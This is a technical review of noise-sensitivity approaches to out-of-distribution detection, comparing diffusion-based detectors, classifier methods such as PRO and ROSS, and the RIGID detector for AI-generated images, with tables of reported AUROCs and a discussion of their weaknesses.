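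Shoushtari and colleagues argue that error and uncertainty must be higher for OOD images, because a denoiser trained on ID data does worse on OOD data than one trained on that OOD data. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example above, the ID denoiser's error on OOD values is indeed higher than that of the OOD denoiser, 0.3125 against 0.2. A detector has to compare it with the ID denoiser's error on ID values, which is 0.5. Uncertainty doesn't help in this example either, since it is 0.5 for every input. (Shoushtari is also an author of DUO, where the decomposition keeps the two comparisons apart.)

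EigenScore gets worse under heavy noise. Using ten noise levels instead of five, with the additional levels at heavier noise, lowered the average AUROC from 0.834 to 0.808. As described earlier, the uncertainty at high noise approaches the covariance of the ID data, for ID and OOD images alike. This explains the decline better than the paper's incorrect argument that every eigenvalue approaches the noise variance.

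The second detector comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*. It divides the squared length of the score, the gradient of the log-density that a diffusion model learns, by a measure of how quickly that gradient changes around the picture:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)} .$$

For data drawn from $p$, the numerator and denominator have the same average, so the ratio should be close to 1 for typical images in high dimensions. For a Gaussian, the ratio is the squared distance from the mean divided by its expected value. Real networks don't follow this exactly, so SCOPED estimates how the ratio is distributed over ID images and flags an image whose ratio is rare among them.

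An unusually low ratio can be as strong a sign of an OOD image as an unusually high one. SCOPED would therefore still work if OOD images were more stable than ID images, so its success is not evidence for the stability hypothesis. Its main advantage is speed, since it needs only two ordinary network runs and two products with the Jacobian, each of which takes about as much computation as another run.

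### How well sensitivity works alone

In DUO's main test, each of four datasets serves in turn as the ID data, with the other three as OOD data and a separate network trained on each ID dataset. The ID dataset therefore supplies both the training data and the reference collection. Every pair uses 500 ID and 500 OOD test images, separate from the 500 calibration images and resized to 32 × 32 pixels where necessary. The table shows the AUROCs that Javid and colleagues report, including those for EigenScore with fixed settings.

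| ID images | OOD images | Sensitivity alone | Reconstruction error alone | DUO (both) | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Faces | CIFAR-100 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.558 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.861 | 0.601 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.988 | 0.148 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
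| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.501 | 0.697 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.899 | 0.122 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
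| **Average** | | **0.856** | **0.704** | **0.897** | **0.838** |

Sensitivity alone was higher for OOD images in eleven of the twelve pairs, and in the twelfth it did no better than guessing. This is the best evidence so far that the stability hypothesis can predict the right direction for single images. The result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is especially notable because CFS, with its own networks trained on CIFAR-10, reached only 0.635 and 0.665 on that pair.

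The table also helps to rule out the possibility that sensitivity depends only on a fixed property of the picture, such as how much fine detail it contains. If it did, swapping the ID and OOD datasets would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and the two values would always add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the two AUROCs for sensitivity add up to 1.85. In each network, the images from its training dataset are the more stable ones, so training must matter, although the choice of layer also differs between the two networks.

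Reconstruction error behaves very differently on the same two datasets, with values of 0.148 and 0.993, which add up to 1.14. Here it mostly reflects the fact that house numbers are easy to denoise, whichever network is used.

This matters for judging DUO's improvement from 0.856 to 0.897. About three quarters of the improvement comes from the three pairs with house numbers as the ID data, where reconstruction error alone is nearly perfect, partly because the OOD images happen to be harder to denoise. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as OOD, the OOD images are easier to denoise, and adding reconstruction error lowers the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839.

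The weakest result is for CIFAR-100 against faces. With 500 images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.018, so the 0.501 for sensitivity is indistinguishable from guessing. Reconstruction error does better at 0.697, but DUO gives it a weight of only 0.32 because rotating CIFAR-100 images barely changes how hard they are to reconstruct. Rotated pictures of animals and vehicles poorly predicted how well each score would detect faces, so the combined score reaches only 0.544.

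DiffPath scored 0.887 on this pair using a network trained on faces, so the images are not inherently hard to tell apart. One possible reason for the difficulty is that CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, so many of its own images may already be ambiguous to the network. OOD images could then be only slightly more ambiguous.

### Inner layers against the output

Javid and colleagues also repeated the test for each decoder layer, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and high-resolution faces as ID data. Intermediate layers generally did better than the earliest layers and the output, and for CIFAR-100 the output was much worse. These results include reconstruction error, which reduces the differences between layers.

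A more direct comparison used sensitivity alone at two low noise levels. The chosen inner layer had a higher AUROC than the output for both CIFAR datasets against house numbers, and for each CIFAR dataset against the other. In the house-number pairs, average sensitivity at the output was about the same for OOD images as for ID images, or lower, so a detector that uses the output has little information to separate them or ranks them in the wrong order.

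EigenScore's results fit this pattern. When the OOD images are house numbers, it does much worse than DUO's sensitivity score for all three ID datasets, averaging 0.786 compared with 0.961. On the other nine pairs, EigenScore averages 0.855 compared with DUO's 0.821. Reading an inner layer therefore seems to help a great deal with one kind of OOD image, with no sign of a general advantage. The comparison is imperfect because EigenScore also uses different noise levels and searches for the strongest directions instead of sampling random ones.

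### Other tests

The remaining tests use the full DUO score, so they don't isolate sensitivity. The values are average AUROCs as Javid and colleagues report them.

| Test | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other and Tiny ImageNet | 0.835 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against scenes and textures | 0.893 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 against house numbers and textures | 0.882 | 0.732 |
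| Faces at 256 × 256 against animal faces and microscope images | 0.999 | 0.716 |

DUO's lead in the near-OOD test comes almost entirely from Tiny ImageNet. Between the two CIFAR datasets, the detectors average 0.767 and 0.761, a difference well within the sampling error. Tiny ImageNet may also be easier to recognise than its content suggests. DiffPath separated it from the CIFAR datasets with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995, but was close to chance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is probably because shrinking Tiny ImageNet's pictures to 32 × 32 leaves traces. Barkley and colleagues guard against such traces in their tests by shrinking the higher-resolution dataset to match the other, then enlarging both in the same way.

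In the scenes and textures test, EigenScore scored higher on all four pairs with scenes, but DUO scored much higher on textures, with 0.947 and 0.832 against EigenScore's 0.756 and 0.627. DUO's ImageNet result combines 0.952 for house numbers with 0.813 for textures. House numbers and textures are both very different from ImageNet's photographs of objects, so the result doesn't show whether DUO would work on the near-OOD photographs where CFS did poorly.

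The most striking result was on high-resolution faces, which DUO separated almost perfectly from animal faces, whereas EigenScore scored 0.532 and *GEPC* scored 0.818. DUO used only eight random directions per noise level in this test because its memory use grows with image size.

Random variation is too small to explain the larger differences. DUO's average on the twelve main pairs had a standard deviation of 0.005 over five random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.017 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, so small differences on those pairs could be due to chance.

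### How much the settings matter

Published averages for these detectors depend heavily on whether their authors used OOD images to choose the settings. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.869 for EigenScore on the twelve pairs, not 0.838. For that figure, they tuned the noise levels separately for each pair on validation images that included 500 from the OOD dataset in question. With the same settings for every pair, their own average is 0.834, close to the value in DUO's comparison. Likewise, their near-OOD average of 0.849 is higher than DUO's 0.835, but it comes from tuned settings. (Their preprint claimed an improvement of up to 5% over the best rival. In the version that Shoushtari and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, the claim is 2%.)

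When CIFAR-100 was tested against faces, tuning the noise levels raised EigenScore's result from 0.448 at the standard levels to 0.700 at the much higher levels that worked best on the validation images. A user who doesn't know that the out-of-distribution images will be faces has no reason to choose those levels.

*SCOPED* also found that results depend on the noise level. With a network trained on faces, using one noise level chosen from ID images gave an average of 0.884 over nine pairs. Choosing the best level for each pair in hindsight raised the average to 0.944, and raised CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.460 to 0.768. The standard version, which combines two levels, averaged 0.892. In DUO's comparison, SCOPED averaged only 0.803 on the same nine pairs, possibly because the networks or settings differed.

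DUO's main results avoid this problem because its settings were chosen without OOD images. The gain from choosing its layer and noise levels with OOD images, described earlier, was smaller than the gains for EigenScore and SCOPED. But Javid and colleagues didn't tune it for every pair, so the smaller gain doesn't show that DUO depends less on its settings.

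## Does the idea hold for ordinary image classifiers?

The evidence for classifiers is more mixed than for diffusion models. It is also less direct, because most tests measure the stability of an output score rather than of internal representations. That score usually varies more for OOD images on CIFAR-10, but the largest test with random noise found that it usually varied less for them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

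### From an output score back to the features

Suppose a classifier computes a score $g$ from its features $\phi$. Let $w$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the features, and $J$ the Jacobian of the features as before. For weak noise of strength $b$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)\approx b^2\,\lVert J^\top w\rVert^2\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert^2\; b^2\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top).$$

The last factor, $b^2\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top)$, is the within-image variance of the features. If a score varies a lot even though $w$ is small, the features must be varying too. The reverse doesn't hold, because the features can change without affecting the score.

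The gradient $w$ also differs between images and between scores, so replacing one score with another can change which of two images looks more stable.

### PRO: the lowest confidence nearby

Chen and colleagues call their detector PRO, for Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection. It replaces an image's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around the image:

$$g^*(x)=\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\,g(x+\delta),$$

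where no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. To approximate this minimum, PRO computes for each pixel value which direction lowers the score, moves every value a tiny step that way, and repeats this up to seven times. It keeps the lowest score it meets, including that of the untouched image. This precaution matters because large steps often raise the score of an OOD image instead of lowering it.

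If the confidence for a pet falls from 97% to 95% and the confidence for a fox falls from 97% to 80%, PRO can distinguish the two images, but plain confidence can't. Chen and colleagues expect this pattern to be strongest in adversarially trained networks, which learn from copies of the training images altered to be as misleading as possible. They prove that if the average loss on these copies stays below $\mathcal{E}$, the lowest confidence near ID images averages at least $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. For example, a loss below 0.2 would guarantee an average of at least about 0.82. The proof covers only why ID images keep their confidence, so it doesn't explain the expected drop for OOD images.

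The table shows PRO applied to GEN, a score based on how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The CIFAR values are averages over six OOD datasets.

| Network | GEN alone, AUROC | GEN with PRO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.903 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (LRR) | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (LRR-CARD-Deck) | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Binary-CARD-Deck) | 0.926 | 0.927 |
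| CIFAR-10, robust (AugMix) | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet, standard, near-OOD | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet, standard, far-OOD | 0.898 | 0.893 |

PRO clearly helped on the standard CIFAR-10 network and on one robust network. The gain looks larger in FPR95, which fell from 41.0% to 29.6% on the standard network and from 42.9% to 19.8% on the robust one. FPR95 here follows OpenOOD's convention and counts wrongly flagged ID images. On the other three robust networks, AUROC barely changed, and FPR95 rose on two of them. Most of the support for the claim that robust training makes PRO much better therefore comes from one network.

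It is also unclear whether adversarial training explains the results. Chen and colleagues took their robust networks mainly from a list of networks that perform well on images with common corruptions such as blur, which is different from resisting deliberate disturbances. Their proof applies only where the loss on deliberately disturbed images is known to be low.

On CIFAR-100, the average combines gains and losses. PRO raised GEN's AUROC against house numbers from 0.814 to 0.855 but lowered it against handwritten digits from 0.783 to 0.758. On ImageNet, PRO slightly improved detection with plain confidence, from an AUROC of 0.760 to 0.769 for near-OOD images, but made GEN slightly worse.

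Chen and colleagues trace this decline to the ID images. With the same limit on the disturbance, confidence on ID images hardly changed in the CIFAR-10 network but changed more in networks with more classes. They conclude that larger models lose the robustness that PRO depends on. But ImageNet images are also larger. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image. PRO pushes every value in the most damaging direction, so the combined effect can be much larger even though each value moves by the same amount.

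### ROSS: 25 random disturbances

Unlike PRO, which uses disturbances chosen to lower the score, *ROSS* tests random noise. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio introduced it in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* and presented it as a Findings poster at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and computes an ordinary OOD score for each copy, where a higher score means the image is more familiar. It then takes the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, and their median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$. Suppose five copies score 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.60. The median is 0.92, and the distances from it are 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.32, so the median absolute deviation is 0.02. The standard deviation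 would be about 0.15, almost entirely because of the 0.60.

ROSS rewards stability only if the median score is already high enough. Let $S_{95}$ be the value that 95% of ID validation images exceed. The final score is

$$S=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The threshold is there because some far-OOD images have scores that are low but very stable, and an unconditional reward would make them look familiar. Even the designers of ROSS, in other words, don't trust stability on its own.

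The table shows each part's average AUROC. Besides confidence and GEN, it includes energy, which summarises the size of the raw outputs, and fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

| Reference data and base score | Median alone | Stability alone | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 0.875 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
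| CIFAR-10, fDBD | 0.868 | 0.756 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10, GEN | 0.837 | 0.705 | 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100, GEN | 0.699 | 0.344 | 0.698 |
| ImageNet, GEN | 0.842 | 0.384 | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, stability alone detects out-of-distribution images better than chance for all four scores. The stability of confidence may mostly reflect confidence itself, since confidence that is already very high has little room to change. Chen and colleagues also report a higher result, 0.898, for plain confidence without noise.

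Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw outputs, and it doesn't level off as confidence approaches 100%. If the raw outputs of two images moved independently and by equal amounts, the energy of the more confident image would vary more, because the gradient of energy with respect to the raw outputs is longer for confident predictions. With ten classes, its length is 1 for a fully confident prediction and 0.32 for an evenly spread one. ID images tend to be the more confident ones, yet their energy was more stable. This suggests that their raw outputs responded less to the noise, and it is the best support for the stability hypothesis in these tests.

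### The order reverses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

An AUROC of 0.344 is evidence of a reversal only if a high AUROC in the table means that ID images are more stable. Stoica and colleagues don't state in their results tables how they oriented the measure. In a plot of its distribution, they negate the deviation so that ID images get larger values. If the tables use the same orientation, AUROCs below 0.5 indicate a reversal.

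Their results for another score, the ratio $S_{\text{med}}/\sigma_{\text{med}}$, confirm this reading. The ratio rewards both a high score and stability when the score is positive. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.833 with confidence but only 0.390 with GEN, probably because GEN scores are negative. GEN is a kind of entropy, which is larger for uncertain predictions, so it needs a minus sign for high scores to mean "familiar". Dividing a negative score by a smaller deviation makes the ratio more negative, which penalizes stability. If an ID image has a median of −2 and a deviation of 0.1, and an OOD image has −4 and 0.4, the ratios are −20 and −10, so the OOD image looks more familiar even though its score is lower and less stable.

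With GEN, the ratio should therefore do badly where ID images are more stable than OOD images and well where they are less stable, and it did. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, stability scored 0.782 and the ratio 0.259. For CIFAR-100 against handwritten digits, where the digits were more stable than the ID images, stability scored 0.182 and the ratio 0.837, above the median's 0.719.

On ImageNet, far-OOD images tended to be more stable than ID images, while near-OOD images were about as stable as ID images. The AUROC was 0.279 for textures, 0.328 for iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and 0.340 for OpenImage-O (a varied set of photographs), all far-OOD datasets. For the near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, it was 0.485 and 0.490, close to the 0.5 expected if the two groups were indistinguishable. Stoica and colleagues describe the results on the larger benchmarks as poor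 separation and compare them with Chen and colleagues' finding that ID and OOD images become hard to tell apart by their instability. That finding fits the near-OOD results but not the far-OOD ones.

Flipping the sign would raise the averages to 0.656 on CIFAR-100 and 0.616 on ImageNet, but lower the CIFAR-10 average with GEN to 0.295.

### Is the base score to blame?

All the results on the larger benchmarks use GEN, which has a peculiar response to noise. Without its minus sign, it is the sum over classes of

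$$p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. Take $\gamma=0.1$, which Chen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a classifier with two classes. The table shows how fast each score changes when the gap between the two raw outputs changes.

| Probability of the top class | Response of confidence | Response of GEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.035 |
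| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.124 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

Suppose noise changes this gap by the same amount in two images, one with a top probability of 0.6 and one with 0.99. The second image's confidence is then 24 times as stable as the first's, but its GEN score is 3.6 times less stable. GEN is an entropy, so it is highest when all classes are equally likely. It is also flat there, so the GEN score is stable when the network's output is close to uniform.

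This could explain why stability did worse with GEN than with confidence on CIFAR-10, and why the order reversed elsewhere. With 100 or 1,000 classes, a network can spread its probability for an unfamiliar picture thinly across them and end up near the flat maximum. Stoica and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing stable far-OOD scores to the network's indifference. But they report the other base scores only for CIFAR-10, so it is unknown whether the order would also reverse with energy or confidence on the larger benchmarks.

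Another possibility is that the noise was too strong. A confident ID image's score can drop more than an OOD image's score that is already low, so strong noise could make ID scores vary more. On CIFAR-100, the median of the noisy GEN scores had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.802 for GEN without noise in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the noise made detection considerably worse. On ImageNet, the corresponding values are 0.842 and about 0.846. The noise barely affected detection there, yet stability still reversed, so overly strong noise can't be the whole explanation.

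Not every kind of sensitivity reverses on larger datasets. Park and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and found the expected order on CIFAR-100 as well, where the largest curvature was 2.2 times as high for near-OOD images as for ID images, and 7.4 times as high for far-OOD images. Although this isn't a noise test, it is a reason not to conclude that networks with many classes are flatter in every sense around unfamiliar images.

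### What stability adds to the median

On the two larger benchmarks, the ROSS score depends almost entirely on the median. Adding stability changed the AUROC from 0.6985 to 0.6983 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.8418 to 0.8421 on ImageNet. The reversal does little harm to ROSS because its reward has little influence there. When Stoica and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against handwritten digits fell from 0.719 to 0.638.

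Even on CIFAR-10, the reward improved the average AUROC for only one of the four base scores, GEN. With energy, it lowered the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.844. But the reward improved FPR95 for three of the four scores, by as much as eight percentage points for GEN.

The relevant figure depends on where the user sets the threshold. At $S_{95}$, ROSS makes the same decisions as the median, because the reward only reorders images already above that threshold. The stability term therefore doesn't help a user who wants to accept 95% of ID images, but it can help one who wants to catch 95% of OOD images, which requires a stricter threshold. OpenOOD's version of FPR95 measures performance at that stricter threshold.

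*TriScore* (2026) also treats stability as one signal among several. It combines energy with two other measures. The first is how much the class probabilities change when it flips the picture or crops it to 90%. The second combines the lead of the top classes with the gradient of that lead at a late feature layer. This gradient corresponds to $w$ above, so it describes how steeply the output responds to the features rather than how steeply the features respond to the pixels. *TriScore* uses ID images to put these two measures on a common scale, then gives more weight to whichever is more unusual for the given picture.

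### Choosing the noise when someone is attacking

ROSS is mainly meant to resist deliberate attacks. An attacker can slightly alter an OOD image to raise its score, or an ID image to lower its score and trigger a false alarm. Stoica and colleagues simulated both attacks with 40 gradient steps, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 of 255 grey levels in the strongest version. The table gives average AUROCs on CIFAR-10, all with GEN as the base score. The first two no-attack values come from Chen and colleagues' tests of the same networks.

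| Detector | No attack | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN alone | 0.903 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| PRO | 0.918 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| ROSS, noise 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| ROSS, noise 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| ROSS, noise 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| ROSS, noise 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

PRO resists attacks that lower ID scores much better than attacks that raise OOD scores, because it already searches for the lowest score near each image. ROSS does not favor either direction, and at a noise level of 0.1 it resists both kinds of attack about equally well.

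Increasing the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 raises the AUROC under the attack on OOD images from 0.189 to 0.543, but lowers the AUROC without an attack by about 0.064. At 0.25, all results are worse than at 0.1. The AUROC under the attack is 0.505 at that level because the detector barely works even without an attack.

Under the strongest attack, even the best of these values is only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, ROSS reached 0.437 and 0.439, far above GEN's 0.037 and 0.059, but it still ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly. Under an attack a quarter as strong, ROSS did well on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.788 for both kinds.

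The attacks targeted the base score, so an attacker who knows about ROSS might do better. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that targets ROSS itself by averaging over random noise, but it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. Their comparison of detectors under attack doesn't include the median by itself, so it doesn't show whether the stability term contributes to the protection. The term may contribute little, since ROSS did about as well with five noisy copies as with 25, even though a deviation estimated from five scores is very crude.

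Because the copies run in parallel, ROSS took only 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 9.6 for plain confidence.

### Training on disturbed features

An older approach uses disturbed pictures only to train the out-of-distribution detector. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) develops it for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a scene and name them. The method reads four layers of the object detector and trains a small second network to distinguish the features of objects in clean training pictures from those of the same objects in disturbed ones. The disturbance moves each pixel in the direction that increases the object detector's error. The second network then classifies the features of a new, undisturbed picture as more like clean or disturbed ones.

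SAFE stands for "sensitivity-aware features", but Wilson and colleagues chose the four layers by their design rather than by measuring their response to noise. Each combines a residual connection, which carries a layer's input forward alongside its output, with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data. Earlier work suggested that residual connections help to preserve differences between inputs and that batch normalisation produces abnormally large activations on OOD data. Sensitivity is therefore desirable here because it guards against feature collapse.

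*SAFE* (2023), the published version, reports an FPR95 of 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for the best earlier detector, with everyday objects from PASCAL-VOC as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data. With MS-COCO as OOD data, FPR95 was also lower, but AUROC was slightly worse (0.870 against 0.890).

The choice of layers affected how well the method worked. On a ResNet-50 network, the four chosen layers gave an AUROC of 0.923 against OpenImages, compared with 0.730 for 16 layers picked at random from the rest and 0.899 for all 60 layers together. Against MS-COCO, however, all 60 layers did slightly better than the four, with an AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.803.

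SAFE shows that the features of unfamiliar objects can resemble those of disturbed familiar ones. It doesn't test the stability hypothesis, since it never measures how an unfamiliar object's features respond to a disturbance.

### Tests on the features themselves

Few researchers appear to have directly measured whether a classifier's internal features vary more for OOD images under repeated random noise. The closest test is in *AdaSCALE*, which perturbs a small part of the image once and measures the effect on the penultimate layer, the last set of features before the class scores. It adds up the absolute changes in the 1% of features that were strongest in the original image.

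Used alone as a detector on an ImageNet ResNet-50, this shift had an AUROC of 0.723 for near-OOD images and 0.681 for far-OOD images. The direction agrees with the stability hypothesis, but the separation is modest and is worse for far-OOD images, which should be easier to detect. In ROSS, output stability showed the opposite pattern on ImageNet, also with a ResNet-50. The datasets and disturbances differ, but the contrast is consistent with the reversal arising in the last step from features to score.

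Large features don't seem to explain the result either, because *AdaSCALE* found that the strongest features of disturbed images tended to be larger for ID images. OOD features shifted more despite being smaller, so dividing by their size would probably widen the gap. The effect also held in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the average shift was 1.14 to 1.78 times as large for OOD images as for ID images across seven datasets.

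*AdaSCALE* normally changes the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the prediction, but choosing 5% at random worked almost as well. The full detector uses the shift to decide how strongly to rescale an image's features before computing its energy. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.790 with the least influential values and 0.787 with random ones, compared with 0.742 for SCALE, a similar method without the shift. The shift therefore adds useful information on ImageNet, even though *AdaSCALE* describes it as ineffective alone.

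AdaSCALE's advantage over other detectors is less certain on smaller datasets. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports an FPR95 of 15.6% for its own method and 39.1% for *AdaSCALE* on one CIFAR-10 network. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, *AdaSCALE* was ahead by 4.5 percentage points. PRO, by contrast, helped most on CIFAR-10.

The share of the image that is disturbed also matters, and Gaussian noise disturbs all of it. When *AdaSCALE* disturbed a random half of the pixel values instead of 5%, its near-OOD AUROC fell to 0.763. Disturbing every value lowered it to 0.731, below SCALE's. These tests all changed each disturbed value by the same large amount, so weaker noise across the whole image might preserve the signal.

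## Can noise sensitivity tell photographs from AI-generated images?

Detectors of AI-generated images come closer to testing the stability hypothesis than most work on classifiers does. Several of them add Gaussian noise to a whole image and measure how much its features change in a general-purpose image encoder such as DINOv2. Photographs serve as the ID data and generated images as the OOD data. Under weak noise, the features of photographs tend to change less than those of images from many older generators. With stronger noise or newer generators, the difference often disappears or reverses.

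### Are photographs the familiar images?

DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of natural images, so photographs should be more familiar to it than generated images. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) treats photographs as in-distribution and generated images as out-of-distribution. Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, hypothesise that the encoder has learned the distribution of real images and therefore represents them more stably than generated ones.

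The analogy is loose, because DINOv2 wasn't trained to tell photographs from other pictures. An X-ray or a scanned watercolour isn't AI-generated, but it may be less like the encoder's training images than a generated picture of a cat on a sofa is. Generators are also trained to imitate photographs, so images from a good one are near OOD at most. Images from different generators differ from photographs in different ways, so a detector that relies on similarity to the training images could work for one generator and fail for another.

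### RIGID's original claims

This line of work began in 2024 with RIGID, which adds light noise to an image and labels it "generated" if the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 features of the original and noisy versions is too low. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means that the features of generated images tend to change more than those of photographs, as the stability hypothesis predicts.

He et al. reported an average AUROC of 0.867 for detecting images from nine generators trained on ImageNet. Scores ranged from 0.721 for DiT, a diffusion model built on a transformer, to 0.939 for BigGAN, an older generator that does not use diffusion. For seven generators of bedroom pictures, the average was 0.877. The best competing detector they tested, a classifier trained on 720,000 images, averaged 0.676 on the ImageNet generators and 0.858 on the bedroom generators.

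He et al. concluded that RIGID works without any knowledge of the generator and isn't sensitive to its own settings. Average precision stayed at 80% or more for noise of up to about 0.17, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They acknowledged that detection was harder for high-quality images, such as those generated by DiT.

RIGID's ImageNet result has held up fairly well. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection*, it averaged 0.836 on the same nine generators. However, the claim that RIGID works for any generator has not held up.

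### The June 2026 audit

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors*, reimplemented RIGID and varied one setting at a time. They used 800 ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators, all from the GenImage benchmark. They tested four noise strengths, took representations from a middle layer and the final layer of DINOv2, and averaged the cosine similarity over three noise draws. The table shows the AUROCs, for the final layer unless marked otherwise.

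| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.851 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.689 | 0.394 |
| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.790 | 0.474 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.371 | 0.169 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.149 |
| All seven | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.614 | 0.361 |
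| All seven, middle layer | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.611 | 0.571 |

At the weakest noise, about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, the AUROC is above 0.5 for every generator, as expected. But with 100 generated images and 800 photographs, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.534 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

At a noise strength of 0.05, which RIGID normally uses, the order reverses for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its images tend to change less than photographs. The same is probably true of Wukong, a related model. At 0.1, the order is clearly reversed for both models, and Midjourney's score is exactly 0.5. At 0.3, ADM is the only generator whose images still tend to change more than photographs.

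At the standard setting, RIGID is very good on BigGAN and worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a difference that its mediocre overall AUROC of 0.691 does not show. Under the heaviest noise, the detector with its sign flipped would reach 0.851 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, far above the 0.534 it reaches under light noise with the assumed sign.

Changing the layer doesn't solve the problem. At a noise strength of 0.05, moving from the final to the middle layer raises the score for Midjourney from 0.589 to 0.841 and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.405 to 0.517, but lowers it for VQDM from 0.831 to 0.480 and for Wukong from 0.444 to 0.402.

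Zhou and Wang also checked that a programming error hadn't caused the reversal. A wrong sign would have reversed the results for all seven generators, not just two. Scores from two runs with fresh noise had a correlation of 0.989. The reversal also appears in the average similarities, which at 0.05 were 0.947 for photographs, 0.957 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.811 for BigGAN.

The averages also show that the low-noise formula no longer holds at a noise level of 0.05. Under that formula, the drop in similarity grows with the square of the noise, so it should be 25 times as large at 0.05 as at 0.01. It grew only about 11-fold for photographs, from 0.0048 to 0.0535, and about eightfold for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, from 0.0052 to 0.0432. The reversal at 0.05 therefore shows that the features of photographs move further than those of generated images once the noise is too strong for the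 linear approximation. It doesn't show that the encoder's Jacobian is smaller at generated images.

Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's pictures are locally smooth, which would make smoothness, not familiarity, the cause of their stability.

### Distance and file format

To test whether distance in feature space could separate generated images from photographs without added noise, Zhou and Wang scored each picture by its average distance to the five nearest of 1,000 other photographs. This control had an AUROC of only 0.568, so the noise response seems to carry information that distance doesn't.

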